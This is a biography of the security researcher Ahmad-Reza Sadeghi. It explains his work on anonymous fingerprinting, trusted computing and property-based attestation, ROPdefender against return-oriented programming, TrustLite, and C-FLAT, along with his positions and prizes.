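# Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi: a professional biography

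## Education and academic posts

Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi is a computer scientist who works on the security of computer systems. He is a full professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany, where he heads the System Security Lab. He received his doctorate in cryptography from Saarland University in 2003, spent the next seven years at Ruhr University Bochum, and then moved to Darmstadt in October 2010.

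Most of Sadeghi's work since his doctorate has been on trusted computing, attestation, hardware-assisted security and federated learning. Trusted computing uses protected hardware to record which software a computer runs and to guard its keys. Attestation lets one machine prove to another what state it is in. This is needed because, as Sadeghi and Winandy (2009) pointed out in *Einsatz von Sicherheitskernen und Trusted Computing*, a secure line between two computers is not enough if neither side knows the condition of the other. Hardware-assisted security protects software with features built into the processor or chip. Federated learning, which his lab took up later, trains one shared model from updates that many participants compute on data they keep to themselves.

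| Year | Post or honour |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Doctorate, Saarland University |
| 2003 | Junior professor, Ruhr University Bochum |
| 2006 | Transfer Prize, Ruhr University Bochum (shared) |
| 2006 or 2007 | Chair for System Security, Ruhr University Bochum |
| 2008 | Karl Heinz Beckurts Prize |
| 2010 | German IT Security Competition Award (to his group) |
| 2010 | Professor, TU Darmstadt |
| 2012 | Director, Intel Collaborative Research Institute for Secure Computing |
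| 2017 | Director, Intel Collaborative Research Institute for Collaborative Autonomous Resilient Systems |
| 2018 | ACM SIGSAC Outstanding Contributions Award |
| 2019 | Founder, Open Lab for Sustainable Security and Safety |
| 2021 | Intel Academic Leadership Award |
| 2022 | European Research Council Advanced Grant |

His official TU Darmstadt biography, *Prof. Dr.-Ing. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi*, is the source for most of the honours. TU Darmstadt (2012) announced the first Intel directorship, and InfoconDB's speaker profile, *Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi*, dates the second to October 2017.

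### Industry and the doctorate

Before entering academia, Sadeghi worked for several years in research and development in the telecommunications industry, at Ericsson and other companies. Neither his official biography nor the shorter ones published by the security conference Black Hat (Black Hat's *Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi*) and a Swedish research network (ELLIIT's *Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi*) give the years. *Coin-Based Anonymous Fingerprinting*, a paper by Pfitzmann and Sadeghi for the EUROCRYPT conference of 1999, lists Saarland University as their address, so his industry years had probably ended by then. The biographies mention no degree before his doctorate.

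Birgit Pfitzmann, a cryptographer at Saarland University, had offered him a research post there. She and the cryptographer Moti Yung examined his thesis. *Secure Fingerprinting on Sound Foundations* built on papers he had written with Pfitzmann and with his colleague Michael Steiner. He submitted it on 24 March 2003 and defended it on 2 May. Some catalogues date it 2004, probably because the university library registered it only in May 2004.

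### Tracing a leaked copy

Digital fingerprinting hides a buyer-specific mark in each sold copy of a digital work, so that the seller can trace an illegal copy to the original buyer. It does not block copying, but Sadeghi treated it as a deterrent for cases where prevention fails. He considered prevention hard to achieve because it needs hardware or software that a skilled owner cannot tamper with.

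A merchant sells a photograph to a buyer. Before handing over the file, he encodes the buyer's number in it through changes too slight for anyone to notice. She cannot remove them without ruining the picture. When he later finds the photograph on a website, he reads the number and looks up whose it is.

The merchant now knows which buyer leaked the picture, but he cannot prove it. He has the marked file because he made it, so he could have put it online and blamed her. An arbiter who sees only the number cannot tell which of them did it. The merchant must therefore never know the marked copy, a property that makes a scheme asymmetric. The
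buyer and merchant produce the copy together using a secret she contributes, and only she receives the marked file. If that file turns up online, the merchant extracts a value from it that only she could have computed. Pfitzmann and Sadeghi (2000), in *Anonymous Fingerprinting with Direct Non-repudiation*, compare this value to a signature under the words "I redistributed".

The merchant can insert a mark he cannot see because the scheme uses commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The buyer picks a large number n whose prime factors only she knows, and seals each bit b of her secret as (−1)^b · x² mod n, with a fresh random x each time. Without the factors, it is infeasible to tell a sealed 0 from a sealed 1. Multiplying two sealed bits gives a sealed bit that holds 0 if the two were equal and 1 if they differed. So the merchant can combine her sealed bits with sealed bits of the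 picture, and she opens the result with her factors. She also gives him zero-knowledge proofs that she has sealed the right values, which reveal nothing else.

Up to this point the merchant still learns his customer's name at every sale, and with it what she reads and watches. In an anonymous scheme he learns her name only after a leak. To achieve this, Pfitzmann and Sadeghi borrowed from digital cash, in particular from a system by Stefan Brands in which a customer stays anonymous unless she spends a coin twice. Their coins have no monetary value. The buyer shows a coin when she buys the picture, and the answer she would give in a second payment is hidden in the picture, so leaking it amounts to spending the coin twice.

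The arithmetic uses a group of q elements, where q is a large prime. Anyone can raise an element to a power, but nobody can feasibly recover the exponent from the result. The group elements g₁ and g₂ are public.

1. The buyer registers with a registration centre, for instance her bank. She picks a secret number i, hands over h = g₁^i and signs h under her real name.
2. The centre signs m = g₁^i · g₂ with a blind signature, which lets her disguise both m and the signature afterwards. She raises m to a random secret power s and obtains a valid coin, m′ = g₁^(is) · g₂^s.
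3. At the sale she shows m′ and gives no name. The pair (is, s) becomes the mark in her copy.
4. If the copy leaks, the merchant extracts the pair and divides the first number by the second modulo q, which leaves i. He computes g₁^i, and the centre looks up the name registered with it.

With the small values q = 11, i = 7 and s = 3, the pair is (10, 3), because 7 × 3 = 21 leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11. Dividing 10 by 3 modulo 11 recovers 7. As long as the buyer leaks nothing, the merchant and the centre cannot link m′ to h even if they pool their records, because for every registered buyer some value of s would have produced the same m′. Her anonymity therefore does not depend on how much computing power they have.

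A weakness of the 1999 version was that the accused buyer had to take part in the trial. Some licences allow a buyer to pass a work on after a while, so the merchant has to prove the terms of the sale as well as the leak. Each coin therefore contains a public key, and the buyer signs the terms with the matching private key. But the centre, which issues the coins, could collude with a merchant to forge a coin that seemed to be the buyer's and sign any terms with it. The arbiter therefore had to summon the accused and ask whether she could produce a different coin from the same registration. If she could, the centre was guilty. Pfitzmann and Sadeghi recognised that this would work badly in practice, because the buyer might be unreachable, claim to have lost her data or password, or be a company that had since dissolved.

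In their 2000 paper, they solved this by making her deposit the coin's public key, K, at registration. She encrypts K as the pair (g₃^(iy) · K, g₃^y), where g₃ is another public element and y a random number, and signs this ciphertext under her real name. Anyone who has the number i can decrypt it by raising the second entry to the power i and dividing the first entry by the result. After a leak the merchant has i, so he can decrypt the deposit and show the arbiter that the key she signed for is the key in the disputed coin. She need not take part, a property called direct non-repudiation. A forged coin fails the test because its key does not match.

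A dishonest buyer might deposit the wrong key, and the centre cannot check it at registration because the real key is still hidden. The buyer therefore also submits K in masked form, as (g₃^j, K^j) with a random j, and proves in zero knowledge that it agrees with the ciphertext. The centre signs this pair along with the coin. Blinding preserves the relation between the two entries, and the merchant, who sees K openly at the sale, checks it then.

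All of this assumes that one person leaks one copy. Several buyers can compare their copies, find the marks wherever the copies differ, and scramble them. A scheme resists collusion if the merchant can still identify at least one culprit, as long as there are fewer than a fixed number of them. Sadeghi used a code by Dan Boneh and James Shaw for this, and described it for five buyers and blocks of three marks. Each copy then has twelve hidden positions in four blocks. The first buyer has 1s everywhere, the second has 0s in block one and 1s after it, the third has 0s in blocks one and two, and so on to the fifth, who has only 0s. The merchant scatters the positions through the work in a secret order.

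Blocks two and three differ only in the third buyer's copy. Colluders who lack that copy cannot tell the two blocks apart, so their changes will affect both about equally. If block three has many 1s and block two has none, the third buyer took part. Three marks per block are far too few to rule out chance, so a real system needs much longer blocks.

The code's length is the main practical objection to the construction. In the thesis, Sadeghi described the construction as the first explicit and reasonably efficient scheme to combine collusion tolerance, asymmetry, anonymity and direct non-repudiation. He and Pfitzmann had been blunter in 2000, conceding that with collusion tolerance the code was too long for the overall system to be called practical. The thesis adds a detailed embedding protocol and a fuller proof of anonymity. It seems fairest to read it as showing that one scheme can have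 all these properties, but as still some way from a design a shop could use.

### How assumptions about discrete logarithms relate

The security of the fingerprinting scheme depends on how hard certain computations are. The best known is the discrete logarithm, which means finding x from g and g^x. Cryptographers usually need other problems to be hard as well. The Diffie-Hellman assumption is that nobody can feasibly compute g^(xy) from g^x and g^y. The square exponent assumption concerns computing g^(x²) from g^x. Pfitzmann and Sadeghi added the inverse exponent assumption, which concerns g^(1/x), because they needed it to analyze the security of their own scheme.

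Two assumptions are equivalent if any method of breaking one yields a method of breaking the other. Sadeghi, continuing work with Steiner, showed that equivalence can depend on a detail that other authors had often left vague. He named this detail granularity, meaning how much of the mathematical setting (the group and the base g) is chosen at random. At medium granularity the group is fixed and g is random, while at high granularity both are fixed.

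A solver for the square exponent problem that works for any base can also solve the inverse exponent problem with one query. Given g and g^x, we use g^x as the base and g as the input. Relative to this base, g has the exponent 1/x, so the solver returns (g^x)^(1/x²), which equals g^(1/x). This change of base isn't possible if the solver works only for a single fixed g.

Sadeghi proved that some of these assumptions are equivalent at medium granularity, while at high granularity no generic algorithm can reduce one to the other. A generic algorithm uses only the group's operations and ignores how the elements are written. Where reductions exist at both levels, those at medium granularity can be much more efficient. A designer who trusts a new assumption because it is equivalent to an older one therefore has to check that the equivalence holds in the setting being used. The result applies beyond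 fingerprinting to other systems built on discrete logarithms.

### Bochum and Darmstadt

Sadeghi had already discussed trusted computing in the thesis as a possible basis for preventing copying. He expected much more robust copy protection to become possible with the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores hashes (short digital digests) of the software loaded at start-up and can sign them. But he added that without a suitable operating system, the chip could not stop users from bypassing the protection. Trusted computing became his main subject in Bochum.

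Sadeghi's junior professorship at Ruhr University Bochum dates from 2003, according to the university's Horst Görtz Institute for IT Security. He still held it in July 2006, when the science minister of Rhineland-Palatinate offered him a full professorship of computer science in Trier, according to Universität Trier's *Rufe nach Trier, Jena und Hamburg erteilt* (2006). He evidently did not take it. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Transferpreis 2006 für RUB-Wissenschaftler*, dated 8 May 2007, lists him as holding the chair for system security in Bochum, so he was promoted in the ten months between the two notices. He shared the Transferpreis with Ammar Alkassar and Christian Stüble, both of whom he had thanked in his thesis as colleagues in Saarbrücken.

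Sadeghi moved to TU Darmstadt as a professor in October 2010, according to the contributor note in Armknecht and Sadeghi (2010), *Using physical fingerprints against product piracy*, an article in the university's research magazine. The note also lists him as head of the system security group and a principal investigator at CASED, the Center for Advanced Security Research Darmstadt. The web address under the article was still that of his Bochum group. TU Darmstadt's *Zwei Jahre LOEWE-Forschungszentrum CASED* (2011) names him among the leading scientists who had strengthened IT security research in the city.

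The magazine article is also about telling copies apart, in this case copies of physical goods. Its fingerprints are accidental variations from manufacturing, such as the values a memory chip contains when it is switched on, so nobody has to insert them. The manufacturer registers them before the product leaves the factory, and a customs officer or dealer can measure them again and check whether they are on file. A missing entry suggests that the product is counterfeit or that a genuine factory has secretly produced more than its client ordered.

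Sadeghi was also editor-in-chief of *IEEE Security and Privacy Magazine* in 2016, and by then had served five years on the editorial board of *ACM Transactions on Information and System Security*, according to Black Hat. He chaired Trust 2008, a conference on trusted computing in Villach, Austria, for which the Horst Görtz Institut's *CfP* (2007) invited papers. TU Darmstadt lists him as a chair or programme committee member for the main security conferences, including ACM CCS, NDSS and USENIX Security, and for DAC, DATE and ICCAD, whose audiences are largely chip designers.

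## Trusted computing research at Ruhr University Bochum

Sadeghi had warned in his thesis that the TPM could not protect much without a suitable operating system, and in Bochum he helped build one. He also tried to fix attestation, which he thought revealed more about a computer than the other party needed to know. His main collaborator on both was his former colleague Christian Stüble, who later worked at the security company Sirrix.

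### How the chip records, reports and seals

The TPM is a passive chip, so other components have to supply the hashes it stores. Programs cannot write arbitrary values to the registers that hold these hashes. They can only extend a register, which makes the chip append the new hash to the old value, hash the two together and store the result.

new value = SHA-1(old value | new hash)

SHA-1 is a standard hash function. Since each value depends on all the earlier ones, loading the same software in a different order produces a different result.

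1. A small piece of start-up code, which everyone has to trust, hashes the BIOS (the built-in program that starts the machine) and the boot record of the disk. The chip stores the result.
2. The boot loader hashes the operating system before starting it, and the chip records that hash too.
3. The operating system can do the same for its own components and for applications.

A tampered boot loader could supply a false hash for the operating system, but by then the chip already holds the boot loader's own hash. The chip ensures that bad software leaves a trace but does not stop it from running, as Poritz, Schunter and colleagues (2004) point out in *Property Attestation*.

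For attestation, the other party, such as a bank, sends a nonce, a random number it has not used before. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce, using a key that never leaves the chip. The nonce prevents the machine from replaying a report made before it was compromised. The machine also sends a log of what it loaded. The bank recomputes the chain of hashes from the log, compares the result with the signed values and decides whether it trusts the logged software.

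Sealing uses the same registers to protect data. A sender encrypts the data together with the register values it requires. Only the TPM can decrypt the package, and it releases the data only if its registers currently hold those values. If someone has altered the operating system on the disk, the next start-up produces different hashes and the TPM does not release the data.

### The objections of 2004

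The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry consortium, wrote the specifications for the TPM. In their 2004 paper *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, Sadeghi and Stüble objected to the TCG's practice of assessing a computer by the exact software it runs.

Their main worry was the effect on competition. A film distributor that wanted to enforce its licence terms would in theory have to examine every operating system at every patch level, but in practice it would approve a few mainstream configurations and refuse the rest, including Linux. They noted that some banks already supported only one operating system, and that attestation would make it impossible to use an unsupported one. Software vendors could similarly use sealing to lock documents to their own programs, for example to prevent the free office suite OpenOffice from reading Word files.

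They also objected to the disclosure itself, because anyone who receives or observes an attestation learns exactly which hardware and software the machine has, which saves an attacker the work of finding out. Sealing also made maintenance risky. A security patch changes the hashes, so data sealed before the patch become unreadable. Sealed data restored from a backup onto a different machine are also unreadable, even if that machine is just as secure.

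The number of possible configurations makes these problems worse. Chen, Landfermann and colleagues later observed in *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* that it grows exponentially with patches, compiler options and software versions. Ten optional patches allow 1,024 combinations. The difficulty is much smaller inside a company whose machines share a handful of known configurations, and Poritz and colleagues accepted that ordinary attestation could work well there. The objections matter most for private computers dealing with outside firms.

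### Attesting properties

Sadeghi and Stüble's answer was property-based attestation, in which a machine proves that it has a required security property without revealing which software it runs. They defined a property only informally, as an aspect of the machine's behaviour that bears on some requirement. Strict separation of processes is one example, and built-in compliance with privacy law is another. They set eight requirements for an ideal mechanism:

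1. **Security:** a machine can attest only configurations that someone has certified.
2. **Accountability:** the participants can detect misconduct by the certifier.
3. **Revocability:** the certifier can withdraw particular TPM versions, for instance after someone has broken the chip.
4. **Non-discrimination:** the party asking can neither favour certain configurations nor learn which one the machine has.
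5. **Unlinkability:** that party cannot link two attestation sessions to each other.
6. **Availability:** sealed data stay readable after a change that preserves the property.
7. **Privacy:** users control which properties their machine attests.
8. **Reduced complexity:** any additions to the TPM stay simple and cheap.

An ideal chip would determine a configuration's properties itself. No such chip existed, so they gave the job to a trusted third party, which evaluates a configuration and signs a property certificate pairing the configuration's hash values with a property. Both sides have to trust this certifier. Chen and colleagues added that, by common practice, certifiers are held responsible only for deliberate misconduct, not for weaknesses they fail to find.

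Something still had to match the machine against its certificate. The TPM could do this, but the chip would be more expensive. If a program on the machine did it, the bank would have to trust that program and the operating system beneath it. Stüble and Klaus Kursawe had earlier suggested encrypting the configuration so that a court could open it after a dispute, but this left the bank unable to check anything at the time. The 2004 paper also sketched a cryptographic proof that the bank could verify immediately.

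### The protocol of 2006

Sadeghi and Stüble worked out such a proof with Liqun Chen of HP Laboratories in Bristol and three Bochum colleagues. Like Sadeghi's fingerprinting scheme, it relies on commitments and zero-knowledge proofs.

The certifier publishes a number n, whose prime factors it keeps secret, and four further numbers R₀, R₁, S and Z. A certificate for configuration c and property p consists of three numbers A, e and v that satisfy

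A^e · R₀^c · R₁^p · S^v ≡ Z (mod n).

Nobody can feasibly produce a valid certificate without the factors of n. The certifier can then go offline, and the attestation runs between the machine and the bank.

1. The bank sends a nonce and names the property p.
2. The TPM picks a random number r and computes the commitment C = g^c · h^r mod P, where g, h and the prime P are public. It signs C together with the nonce. The random r hides c.
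3. Software on the machine disguises the certificate. It picks a random w and replaces A with A · S^w and v with v − we. The equation still holds, because the two changes cancel out.
4. The software proves in zero knowledge that the configuration inside C is the one in the disguised certificate.

The bank checks the TPM's signature and the proof. It learns that a certified configuration with property p is running, but nothing about which one. Chen and colleagues proved the protocol secure in a model that treats the hash function as perfectly random, assuming that discrete logarithms are hard to compute and that a stronger variant of the assumption behind RSA encryption holds. Their security proof covers only the cryptography, and they conceded that on the TPM machines then available, an attacker could observe or alter the traffic between the processor and the chip.

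Certificates can also go out of date, for instance when someone finds a vulnerability in a certified system. For each withdrawn configuration c′, both sides compute G = C / g^(c′). If the machine has that configuration, the powers of g cancel and G equals h^r. The machine picks a random β, sends D = (h^r / G)^β and proves that it calculated D correctly. If D is 1, the machine has the withdrawn configuration. Any other value shows that it does not, without revealing c. Each withdrawn configuration needs its own D, so the work grows with the length of the list.

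The certifier usually publishes this list, but the protocol also lets the bank and the customer negotiate one, which seems to allow discrimination again. A bank strong enough to dictate the list could include every Linux configuration it knows. A machine running one of them would then fail, and the failure would also reveal that it runs Linux.

### Two customers and a bank

Suppose a bank admits only machines that isolate processes, so that a virus in one program cannot read the memory of another. Anna runs Linux and Ben runs Windows, each on top of a small kernel that enforces the separation. Anna's machine has the register value 7A and Ben's has C4 (real values are much longer).

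With ordinary attestation, the bank receives 7A from Anna and C4 from the other customer. If its list of approved systems contains only C4, it turns Anna away. With property-based attestation, both customers hold certificates for "isolates processes", so both proofs succeed, and the bank cannot tell which customer uses Linux.

Anna then installs a kernel patch, which changes her configuration to 7B. Her certificate is for 7A, so the proof no longer works until she gets one for 7B. Her banking key is also sealed to 7A. Sadeghi and Stüble proposed an update function for this case. Before the change takes effect, the machine checks for a certificate showing that 7B has the same property, and then seals the key to 7B.

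This depends on how quickly the certifier works. If the patch fixes a serious vulnerability, the certifier may withdraw 7A before it has finished evaluating 7B. Anna's machine then fails whether or not she installs the patch.

The harder problem is evaluating a configuration's properties. Sadeghi and Stüble wrote that determining or comparing them was "difficult, if not impossible" in practice, and that content providers could not formally specify what they wanted. They hoped that programs might one day come with machine-checkable proofs of their behaviour. Two years later, Chen and colleagues still listed the automatic derivation of complex properties as a topic for further research. Property-based attestation therefore passes a difficult evaluation from the bank to the certifier, who has no better method for it. In 2008, Sadeghi, Löhr and colleagues described a variant that needs no certifier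 in *Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party*.

Researchers at IBM's Zurich laboratory had much the same idea at about the same time. In a report dated 10 May 2004, Poritz and colleagues criticised ordinary attestation on similar grounds and proposed a "verification proxy". The proxy receives the full list of hashes, looks up the certified properties and passes only those on to the verifier. Chen and colleagues describe the IBM proposal as the later of the two, though both date from 2004. The groups also knew each other. Michael Waidner, one of the IBM authors, had written a report with Stüble and Pfitzmann in 2001 on PERSEUS, the security kernel that the Bochum group later used.

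### A small kernel beneath Linux

Every form of attestation described so far covers only the computer's state at start-up. If an attacker takes over the operating system an hour later, the signed hashes are still correct but reveal little about the computer's current state. Sadeghi and Stüble considered the operating systems of the time unfit for this reason, and the European Multilaterally Secure Computing Base (EMSCB) project aimed to provide something better.

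Its starting point was PERSEUS, which originated at Saarland University in 1999 in cooperation with IBM in Zurich. A conventional kernel combines drivers, file systems and network code in one block with full control over the machine. A microkernel manages only processes, memory and communication between processes, and leaves everything else to separate programs. In *European Multilateral Secure Computing Base*, Sadeghi, Stüble and Pohlmann put the Linux kernel at more than 2.8 million lines of code and L4, the microkernel they used, at about 7,000. Experts can realistically examine a program as small as L4, and perhaps prove it correct.

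Linux runs on top of this layer as one task among several, so users keep their familiar programs. Sensitive applications run beside Linux, where a virus that infects it cannot reach them. The project called the resulting platform Turaya. According to Pohlmann (2015), in *Dokumente sicher im Griff*, the partners were Ruhr University Bochum, TU Dresden, the Institute for Internet Security in Gelsenkirchen and the companies Sirrix and escrypt, with funding from the federal economics ministry.

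One prototype protected online banking. Sadeghi and Winandy described a program, called a wallet, that holds the user's passwords and runs in its own compartment, apart from the browser. When the user logs in, the wallet checks the bank's certificate and sends the password directly to the bank. The browser never receives the password, so malware in the browser cannot steal it. At shutdown, the machine seals the stored passwords to the configuration of the kernel and the wallet.

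By then trusted computing had a poor reputation. Critics such as Ross Anderson of Cambridge feared that vendors and media companies would use it to control other people's machines, leading to censorship, loss of privacy and restrictions on what owners could do. Sadeghi and Stüble called most of these complaints speculative but shared some of the concern. The EMSCB proposal cites their own 2003 magazine article among the critical literature.

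In response, the project set out to build an open alternative to the security kernel that Microsoft was planning for Windows. Anyone could inspect the source code of the critical parts and confirm that it contained no hidden censorship. Property-based attestation would protect Linux users from exclusion. The platform would compare a program's licence terms with the owner's rules and refuse to install it if they conflicted. Sadeghi and colleagues also argued that competition would discipline Microsoft, as they believed Linux had already done.

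This addresses the fear of hidden functions better than the fear of losing control. An owner can read and change the kernel's source code, but a changed kernel has a new hash and no certificate, so providers will refuse it until someone has evaluated it. An owner who rejects a licence keeps control of the machine but cannot use the program. The project openly aimed to enforce licences for music and films, though it acknowledged that users could always make analogue copies. It also had ties to the industry through Sirrix, which Pohlmann (2013), in *Eine Diskussion über Trusted Computing*, lists among the TCG's more than 170 member firms, alongside Microsoft and Intel.

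### Prizes from 2006 to 2010

Sadeghi's first prize in this period was for his close work with industry. He shared the 2006 Transferpreis, worth 5,000 euros, with Stüble and Alkassar of Sirrix. Ruhr University Bochum gives the prize for turning academic knowledge into marketable products. The university named two results of their cooperation, Turaya and a single encryption system for internet, ISDN and mobile calls. Sirrix had opened an office in Bochum because of the cooperation and was selling the technology from there.

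Sadeghi received the Karl Heinz Beckurts Prize in 2008. According to TU Darmstadt, it recognised his research on trusted computing and its transfer to industrial practice. The Karl Heinz Beckurts-Stiftung lists Thomas Scheibel and Peter Seeberger as the other two winners that year. The foundation honours scientific and technical work that has stimulated industrial innovation or is likely to, and each prize was worth 30,000 euros in 2007 (idw, 2007).

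Sadeghi, Lucas Davi and Marcel Winandy won second place and 60,000 euros at the 2010 German IT Security Award for ROPdefender, a tool that defends against return-oriented programming. The work came from Bochum, although the Horst Görtz Stiftung's *Deutscher IT-Sicherheitspreis* (2012) lists Sadeghi under his new address in Darmstadt. The tool grew out of Davi's master's thesis, and *ROPdefender* (Davi, Sadeghi and Winandy, 2010), the first version, appeared as a Bochum report in March 2010.

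Return-oriented programming is an attack that takes over a program while it runs. When a program calls a function, it stores the address to return to afterwards. The attacker overwrites such addresses so that the program jumps between short fragments of its own code that together do what the attacker wants. Attestation at start-up cannot detect this, because the attacker adds no new code and the hashes stay the same. ROPdefender keeps protected copies of all return addresses, known as a shadow stack, and checks each address against its copy when the function ends. A mismatch indicates an attack. Intel has since built a shadow stack into its processors, and the security conference AsiaCCS gave the ROPdefender paper its Test of Time Award 15 years after publication, as HGI's *Lucas Davi Honored with ACM AsiaCCS Test of Time Award* reports.

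## The Darmstadt lab, the Intel institutes and hardware security

### ROPdefender

Davi and Sadeghi both had Darmstadt addresses by the time the final ROPdefender paper appeared at AsiaCCS in March 2011. ROPdefender used a shadow stack, which keeps protected copies of return addresses. Davi and colleagues cited several earlier tools that did the same, but some needed a program's source code, which users rarely have, and others checked only the return instructions that the compiler had put at the end of each function.

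That leaves a gap on Intel processors, whose instructions vary in length. A jump into the middle of an instruction makes the processor read the same bytes as different instructions. Davi and colleagues gave this example:

b8 13 00 00 00 | e9 c3 f8 ff ff

Read from the start, these bytes load a number and then jump elsewhere. Read from the third byte, they begin

00 00 | 00 e9 | c3

which is two additions and a return, because c3 is the code for a return instruction. The programmer never wrote that return, so a tool that guards only the intended ones misses it. An attacker can build a whole attack from such fragments.

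ROPdefender checks every return, intended or not. It runs on Pin, a tool that inserts extra code into a program as it runs. Most of the practical difficulty came from harmless programs that break the usual order of calls and returns. If function A calls B, B calls C and C calls D, the program may jump straight from D back to A. The next return then fails to match the latest address on the shadow stack. ROPdefender discards addresses until it finds a match, and reports an attack only if it finds none.

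With ROPdefender, integer benchmarks took on average 2.17 times as long to run and floating-point ones 1.49 times as long. Much of the slowdown came from Pin, since programs running under Pin alone took 1.58 and 1.15 times as long. Firefox remained usable. The researchers also opened a malicious PDF file that used a real attack on Adobe Reader, which virus scanners did not yet recognise. ROPdefender detected the attack after 31 seconds and shut the program down.

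Intel's later hardware shadow stack avoids most of this overhead. *Do we still need canaries in the coal mine?* (2024) describes hardware shadow stacks as operational in ordinary PCs and servers.

ROPdefender's main limitation is that it checks only returns. Attackers can also chain fragments with indirect jumps, whose destinations the program computes as it runs. Davi and colleagues acknowledged this and thought a defence seemed impossible without some knowledge of the program's structure. Another paper at the same 2011 conference introduced one such attack, jump-oriented programming. That paper too received the conference's Test of Time Award in 2026, according to NUS Computing's *Associate Professor Liang Zhenkai Receives ACM AsiaCCS 2026 Test-of-Time Award* (2026).

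Davi started his own research group at the University of Duisburg-Essen in December 2016. He and Sadeghi have continued to work together, and TU Darmstadt's *Project Areas* lists them as joint leaders of an attestation project.

### The first Intel institute

Intel and TU Darmstadt opened the Intel Collaborative Research Institute for Secure Computing on 24 May 2012. It was Intel's first research centre for IT security outside the United States, and it worked on mobile devices and embedded systems, the small computers inside other products. Sadeghi directed the institute, and Intel's Matthias Schunter was its chief technologist. Schunter was one of the IBM researchers who had proposed their own form of property attestation in 2004.

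Intel provided money and staff, and a team of its researchers worked at the university. The opening announcements for this institute and its successor do not include the amount Intel paid. According to TU Darmstadt, the state of Hesse contributed 180,000 euros from EU structural funds over three years to help turn the institute's results into products.

N. Asokan, a professor at the University of Helsinki, brought his group into the institute in 2013. The group began work on 1 August, and Intel and the university announced the collaboration in October. According to the university, the group studied mobile malware and phone security that ordinary people would find easy to use.

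Aalto University, also in Finland, joined in 2014. That December, Intel extended the collaboration by two years, to 2017, after a competition among four of its collaborative institutes based on their first results. *Congratulations* (2014), a notice on the website of the Darmstadt cybersecurity centre ATHENE, lists run-time attacks and security protocols for "billions of devices" among the institute's subjects.

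### TrustLite: memory access by code address

*TrustLite* came out of this collaboration in 2014. Two of its four authors, Patrick Koeberl and Steffen Schulz, worked at Intel Labs, and the prototype extended an Intel research processor. The design was for chips too cheap to include a separate security chip or the memory management of a PC.

Many small chips have a memory protection unit, which checks each memory access against a table of rules. An ordinary unit distinguishes only between the operating system and user programs, and the operating system sets the rules. An attacker who takes over the operating system therefore controls all memory. TrustLite's unit also checks the address of the instruction making the access, so a rule can give one piece of code access to data that even the operating system cannot read.

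Consider a hospital pump that has to prove to a server that it runs the approved software. The pump and the server share a secret key. The chip's rules look like this, with invented addresses:

| Memory | Addresses | Attestation routine | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation routine | 100–199 | read, run | read, enter at 100 |
| Operating system | 200–599 | read | read, write, run |
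| Key | 800–815 | read | no access |
| Routine's working memory | 820–899 | read, write | no access |
| The rules themselves | 900–949 | read | read |

1. The server sends a nonce. The operating system passes it on and jumps to address 100.
2. The attestation routine reads the operating system's code at 200–599.
3. An instruction at address 140 reads the key at 800. The unit finds a rule that lets code at 100–199 read that address, and allows it.
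4. The routine computes a keyed hash of the nonce and the code. The server computes the same value for the approved software and compares the two.

Suppose malware has taken over the operating system. If its instruction at address 350 tries to read the key, the unit finds no matching rule and blocks the access. The malware cannot jump to address 140 either, because outside code may enter the routine only at address 100. It could interrupt the routine just after the key is loaded into the processor's registers, but TrustLite's hardware saves the registers in the routine's own memory and clears them before the operating system regains control.

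The malware cannot change the rules either, because a small program called the Secure Loader runs first after every reset, writes the rules and makes them read-only.

The idea of a key that only attestation code can read came from SMART, a 2012 design that kept the code in permanent memory. TrustLite made the access rules programmable, so a manufacturer can update the routine. It also allowed interrupts, which many devices need to respond in time. But malware that interrupts the attestation routine halfway could copy itself into memory the routine has already read. SMART avoids this by disabling interrupts during attestation, and a designer using TrustLite could do the same.

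A version that protects one routine needs little extra hardware, adding about 7 per cent to the prototype processor's registers and 4 per cent to its logic blocks. Interrupting a protected routine takes 42 processor cycles instead of 21.

Koeberl and colleagues assumed that the protected code has no exploitable bugs and that the attacker does not physically tamper with the chip. In their design, the number of memory regions is fixed at manufacture, and a protected region cannot be reassigned until the next reset. *TyTAN*, a later design by Brasser, El Mahjoub and colleagues, isolates tasks that can be configured while the device runs and adds guarantees about response times.

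### Attesting what a program does

TrustLite can protect an attestation routine, but hashing a program's code does not detect return-oriented programming. Sadeghi, Asokan, Davi and others addressed this in 2016 with C-FLAT, which attests the path a program takes while it runs.

C-FLAT divides the program into numbered blocks. Each time the program enters a block, C-FLAT hashes the block's number together with the previous hash, much as a TPM extends a register. If the program can go from block 1 to block 4 through either block 2 or block 3, the path 1-2-4 gives a different final hash from 1-3-4. The device signs or otherwise authenticates the final hash and sends it to the verifier.

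This also catches attacks that a shadow stack misses. Suppose block 2 performs a normal operation and block 3 a privileged one. An attacker can make the program run block 3 by changing the variable that selects between them, without overwriting a return address. The program permits every jump, but the hash shows that it took the privileged path.

Loops complicate the method because each extra repetition would produce a new hash. C-FLAT therefore hashes each path through a loop separately and reports how often the program took it. *Remote Attestation*, a tutorial by Asokan and Paverd, describes a prototype on a Raspberry Pi that had to rewrite the program to record its path. *LO-FAT*, by Dessouky, Zeitouni and colleagues (2017), moved the recording into hardware. According to Asokan and Paverd, this removed both the rewriting and the slowdown.

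The verifier still needs to know which paths are acceptable. Asokan and Paverd left open how to scale this up and asked whether a device could attest properties instead of measurements. Sadeghi and Stüble had proposed this for PCs in 2004.

Another joint project, SEDA (2015), arranges large groups of devices in a tree so that a verifier can check the whole group more efficiently than by contacting each device in turn.

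### The second institute and the awards

The Intel Collaborative Research Institute for Collaborative Autonomous and Resilient Systems, or ICRI-CARS, opened on 17 October 2017. It studied the security, safety and privacy of machines that work together, such as drones, self-driving cars and industrial robots. Sadeghi was again the director. The partners were Aalto University, Ruhr University Bochum, the University of Luxembourg and TU Wien, and the headquarters were in Darmstadt. TU Darmstadt's *Neues CARS Lab* (2017) reports that several Intel researchers were to work there and names TrustLite as one of the first institute's results.

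The announcements of the institute's opening gave no end date. Sadeghi still headed it in 2018, and by 2022 his collaborations with Intel also included a centre for Private AI. In 2019 he founded the Open Lab for Sustainable Security and Safety (OpenS3 Lab) with the Chinese technology company Huawei.

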